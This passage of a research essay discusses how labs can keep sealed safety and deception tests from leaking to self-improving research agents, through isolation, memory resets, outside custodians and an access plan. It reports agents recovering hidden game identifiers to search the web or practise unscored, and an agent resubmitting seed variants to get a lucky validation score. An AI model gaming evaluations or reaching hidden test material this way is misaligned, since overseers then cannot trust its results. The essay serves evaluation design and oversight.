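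These measures take some engineering time but have few other drawbacks. They can't protect items that are already public, though. In pilot runs for *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), agents with internet access worked on SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. The withheld problems came from a public database, and the researchers found it nearly impossible to stop the agents from inadvertently leaking information about them. The researchers then restricted internet access but left some network access in case agents needed to install software. No agent tried to, so full isolation wouldn't have hindered their work.

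Safety researchers may need the web more, but a prepared library could replace much of it. In Chen and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, agents without internet access closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score when they had a literature review and 20.7% when they didn't, though each condition was run only once.

Returning only aggregate results hides which items a model failed. Chen and colleagues did this for the benchmarks their agents optimised, and the experiments with one-bit feedback suggest that agents can often work with even less information. But a total can still reveal too much if it covers few items. If the deception test reports flattery separately and has only three flattery items, the agent gets close to an item-by-item result.

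Evaluation logs can leak through error messages, folder names and summaries. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for agents that learn from experience, gives each attempt a new workspace without the evaluator's files or any record of earlier attempts. In *EvoWeave* (2026), which studies how agents reuse experience, the official evaluator runs only after a task ends, and none of its output enters the agents' memory.

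An agent without logs can't tell a bad method from a crashed evaluation. Evaluators could solve this by returning one of a few prewritten messages, such as "scored", "model failed to load" or "out of memory". They should also give files neutral names, since a name like "scheming_test.py", a hypothetical example from Bowkis and colleagues, would reveal what is being tested.

### The test's name and existence

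If an agent doesn't know a test's name, it can't look the test up and is less likely to recall what it read about the test in training. Chen and colleagues did not reveal the name of their held-out benchmark.

An agent can identify a test even when the prompt leaves out its name. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Early versions of the set-up exposed enough information for an agent to recover a game's real identifier, search the web or start a second copy of the game for unscored practice. The researchers excluded results from those versions and moved the agent into an isolated container. In a related study, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the evaluation software also gives each game a random alias. The researchers describe their precautions as engineering controls,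 not a formal guarantee.

Hiding the test's existence from agents may do more harm than good, because it removes a reason for them to prefer methods that work broadly, and many would guess that it exists anyway. A lab should probably tell agents that the test exists and reveal nothing else about it.

### Memory after a sealed result

If an agent learns a sealed result, the lab can delete the agent's notes before letting it continue. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* describes a similar step before each independent run, which clears everything the agent's software has saved except its login and a few settings.

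This also deletes useful lessons, but a lab can avoid most of the loss by copying the agents' files just before the sealed test runs. Nothing in the copy can depend on the result, so a fresh agent can start from it and keep all the earlier lessons.

Deletion works only if the lab knows where the information went. Lu and colleagues stopped using the exposed meta-agent's notes and a later version built on them. But their system also kept an archive where meta-agents could read the scores and change logs of other versions. The researchers have no evidence that information about the held-out task spread this way, but their audit couldn't rule it out because they hadn't recorded which agents read which scores and logs.

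Information can also end up in a model's weights, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that deleting a database is then not enough to reset the agent. If a lab trains its next research agent on transcripts that mention a sealed result, it may have to return to an earlier version of the model to remove that information. Keeping those transcripts out of training is much easier.

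Long-lived notes may also be less useful than they look. Lu and colleagues scored their agents by how far they beat a standard training recipe, measured in standard deviations of that recipe's results. Over five generations of notes, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 10.5 to 14.3 on the three tasks used to develop the notes. On three held-out machine learning tasks, it rose from 8.7 to 9.8 after one generation but fell to 8.2 by the end. The first generation mostly added general advice, while later ones added more and more recipes for the development tasks.

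The held-out changes may be noise because each task had three runs, and GPT-5.5 did benefit from the final notes on held-out tasks. Still, Opus would have lost little on new machine learning tasks if the researchers had deleted everything after the first generation.

Separate forums stop one team's sealed result from reaching another team. The closest experiment is a single run by Chen and colleagues without a forum. The best method closed less of the gap in that run, but the run cut off all sharing. A lab could keep a common forum for results on open tests and let every team post there except those that know a sealed result, though some teams would then repeat each other's work.

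### Passing on a short written method

A stricter option is to give a fresh agent only a short description of the method, as Bertran and colleagues did in their compression experiment on ordinary machine learning tasks. This blocks anything in the code, notes and logs that doesn't fit in the description. A commenter on Arcadia Impact's case studies proposed a version in which the first agent submits instructions and the evaluator scores only what a second agent builds from them. The instructions would have to be clear enough for another agent to follow, so people should be able to follow them too.

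Chen and colleagues' agents already wrote suitable documents. Each agent described its method before training, and the system froze the description before anyone saw a result. The description therefore can't contain its own method's score, but someone who picks one description out of many may reveal which method did best.

Written rules can also lose important conditions. In *GDPevo*'s court administration tasks, an agent studied worked examples with their answers and wrote rules for later attempts. Accuracy with these rules was 73.9% on the examples but only 39.8% on new cases, compared with 48.4% on new cases without rules. For example, the agent noticed that several answers left out certain fees and concluded that courts should never charge them, when the fees actually depended on the jurisdiction and date. In a set of engineering tasks, however, another agent's rules raised accuracy on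 new cases from 51.2% to 80.2%. Because rules can either help or hurt, a lab would need to check each set of rules on open data before relying on it.

### Running the test once, then retiring it

If a lab runs a sealed test only after it has chosen its final model, the result can't have influenced that model. nostalgebraist proposed this for some tests, and Chen and colleagues kept Petri for the end of their small-model experiments. The drawback is that the lab discovers problems late, when fixing them takes a lot of work.

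It may also miss evidence from earlier in training. One of the Claude 4 system card's co-authors said in reply to nostalgebraist that tests on early snapshots had been informative, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point in its development. A lab can keep most of this benefit by saving the snapshots and testing them after choosing the final model.

Once a lab has used a test's result to guide a repair, it should treat that test as open. Similarly, Lu and colleagues say that choosing the notes with the best held-out score would require another untouched set of tasks. New tests take work to write, and they make progress harder to track because they may be easier or harder than the old ones. Running the old and new tests on a few saved models would show how the scores compare.

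Replacing the tests doesn't solve the problem permanently. Another co-author of the Claude 4 card explained that Anthropic didn't use a fixed set of tests, so passing would mean improving the model until the best attempts to provoke bad behaviour failed. The co-author conceded that this only moves nostalgebraist's concern "one level up", since developers can also adapt to a changing set of tests, though it takes longer.

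### Giving the test to an outside body

If an outside organisation holds the test, the developer's agents can't read its items, and the developer can't quietly rerun the test until a model passes. *Closed-Source Evaluations* proposes that evaluators keep their tools secret from AI labs, which would then have to anticipate failures instead of arguing that their models are safe. The proposal leaves open who would monitor the evaluators.

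Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a related argument for outside assessments of training runs. A developer may have no commercial reason to look for scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own goals, if the scheming is hard to observe.

Governments already do some outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three Anthropic models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, in simulations where the model worked as a research assistant at an AI lab, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that TRAINS, a US government taskforce, hasn't disclosed which benchmarks it will use. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to supply models with few or no guardrails for government testing.

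These arrangements show that outside testing is practical, but not that it prevents leakage. AISI worked with Anthropic, and a developer that learns it has failed a secret test will still respond to the result. The outside body therefore needs to set its own limit on how often it tests successive versions. It also needs early access to the model and enough time to test it, which could delay a release.

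### Can a lab just tell agents not to look?

*GDPevo* found that isolating agents from test material is more reliable than asking them not to look at it, because isolation gives them the same information however much they explore their files. Asking is easier than building a barrier, but it can backfire, since an agent told to stay out of the deception test's folder learns that the test exists.

The commenter on Arcadia Impact's case studies also described an informal project in which instructions not to overfit failed. Claude Fable had to write a program that redraws images as polygons, as similar to the originals as possible. Claude could use one set of images freely and get scores on a hidden validation set. The commenter told it that its true goal was to do well on a third set, which it couldn't query, and that it shouldn't overfit the other two. Its last 13 submissions were still variations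 of one algorithm with different random seeds, an attempt to get a lucky validation score.

This was one run of a personal project. The commenter had also told Claude that it wasn't done until it had submitted 20 times, which may have contributed, because Claude had to keep submitting even if it ran out of ideas. Software that rejected near-duplicates, or permission to stop early, might have worked better than a reminder about the true goal.

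Lu and colleagues also told their meta-agents to record lessons that would transfer, not rules for particular tasks, but the notes still became more specialised. Instructions are more useful where a lab can't enforce a rule. For example, a lab can ask agents to report any test material they come across.

### What people reveal by their decisions

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* counts decisions by people who know a sealed result as feedback, and access rules for agents don't cover those decisions. One decision reveals little, as when the manager chose among three recipes. But if a manager checks new scores on the 200-item test every week and picks one of five recipes each time, there are nearly 10 million possible sequences of decisions after ten weeks, and the ceiling reaches 22 points. Doing nothing can also reveal a result. If everyone knows that a failed test would stop the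 project, they can infer from another week of funding that the model passed.

A lab can't avoid this completely, because a safety test is pointless if nobody will act on a failure. But it can make fewer decisions and limit the options for each. If the lab writes down its response to each possible result before the test, an auditor can count the options and check that the manager kept to them. The lab can also stop people who know the result from writing prompts for agents, though in a small team that might exclude the person best qualified to plan the repair.

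### Debugging, guesswork and outside scrutiny

Withholding detailed sealed-test results from agents hinders debugging less than it may seem, because agents need detailed feedback mostly during development, when they can get it from open tests, as the agents in He and colleagues' study did. Debugging is harder when a model passes every open test but fails the sealed one. People can then read the failures on items reserved for diagnosis. If the model is already in use and may be causing harm, the lab should open the whole test, even though it will then need a new one.

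A capable agent may also guess what a sealed test measures from published papers or from the open tests it receives. Access rules can't prevent this, but a broader test makes the guess less useful. If all 200 items involve cover-ups, an agent that raises honesty about cover-ups from 60% to 90% raises the score by 30 points. If the items are split equally among eight kinds of lie, the same improvement adds less than 4 points, and the agent must also work on the other seven kinds to do well. However, the lab then learns less about each kind, because a score based on 25 items has a standard error of about 10 points.

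Secrecy also makes a test harder for outsiders to check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, partly because some depend on internal testing software. It adds that this is common among leading developers. A sealed safety test would be even harder to check, and readers would have to trust that its items were good.

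*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), says that evaluators should state what they are measuring, how they measured it and why the method suits the purpose. They can do this without publishing the items, but a precise description would help future agents guess what the test rewards. A lab could publish a general description at first, let outside experts inspect everything in confidence, and release the items and results when it retires the test. One of the Claude 4 co-authors suggested something similar, with neutral experts reading Anthropic's internal examples and small tests and saying whether they agreed with its conclusions.

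### An access plan for the 200-item test

Suppose the lab gives its deception test to a custodian at an outside organisation. The custodian randomly reserves 50 items for diagnosis and seals the other 150. Before development starts, the lab and the custodian agree that a model passes if it is honest on at least 135 of the 150 sealed items, and that the lab gets two attempts. The table shows who sees what.

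| Stage | Research agents | Project staff | Custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Open tests in full detail, the shared forum, their own notes, and the fact that a hidden test exists | The same, plus the pass mark | The 200 items |
| Choice of final model | Nothing new | The chosen model, which they can no longer change | The chosen model and a copy of the agents' files |
| First sealed run | Nothing | Pass or fail | Scores, logs and conversations |
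| Repair, if the model fails | The files copied before the run, and a repair brief | The repair brief | Nothing new |
| Second sealed run | Nothing | Pass or fail | Scores, logs and conversations |
| Check with a different test | Nothing | Pass or fail | Scores, logs and conversations from the new test |
| Retirement | All 200 original items | All 200 original items and the results | A replacement test |

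If the first model fails, a reviewer who hasn't seen any of the 150 sealed items reads its failures among the 50 and writes the repair brief. Fresh agents then start from the copied files and the brief. Their new model can depend on the 150 items only through the fact that the first model failed, so the ceiling on the error rises from 11.1 points to 12.1. If the reviewer had also read the sealed conversations, the brief could have contained much more information about the sealed items.

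The two-attempt limit also keeps the chance of passing by luck to about 10% for a model that is honest 85% of the time, if the attempts are independent.

The repair brief tells the agents what kind of deception the test contains, so the plan includes a different test, written by other people and with a different mix of situations. The custodian runs this test once, before release. If the model fails it, the lab will need another new test to check the next repair, so it should commission at least one spare before the project begins.
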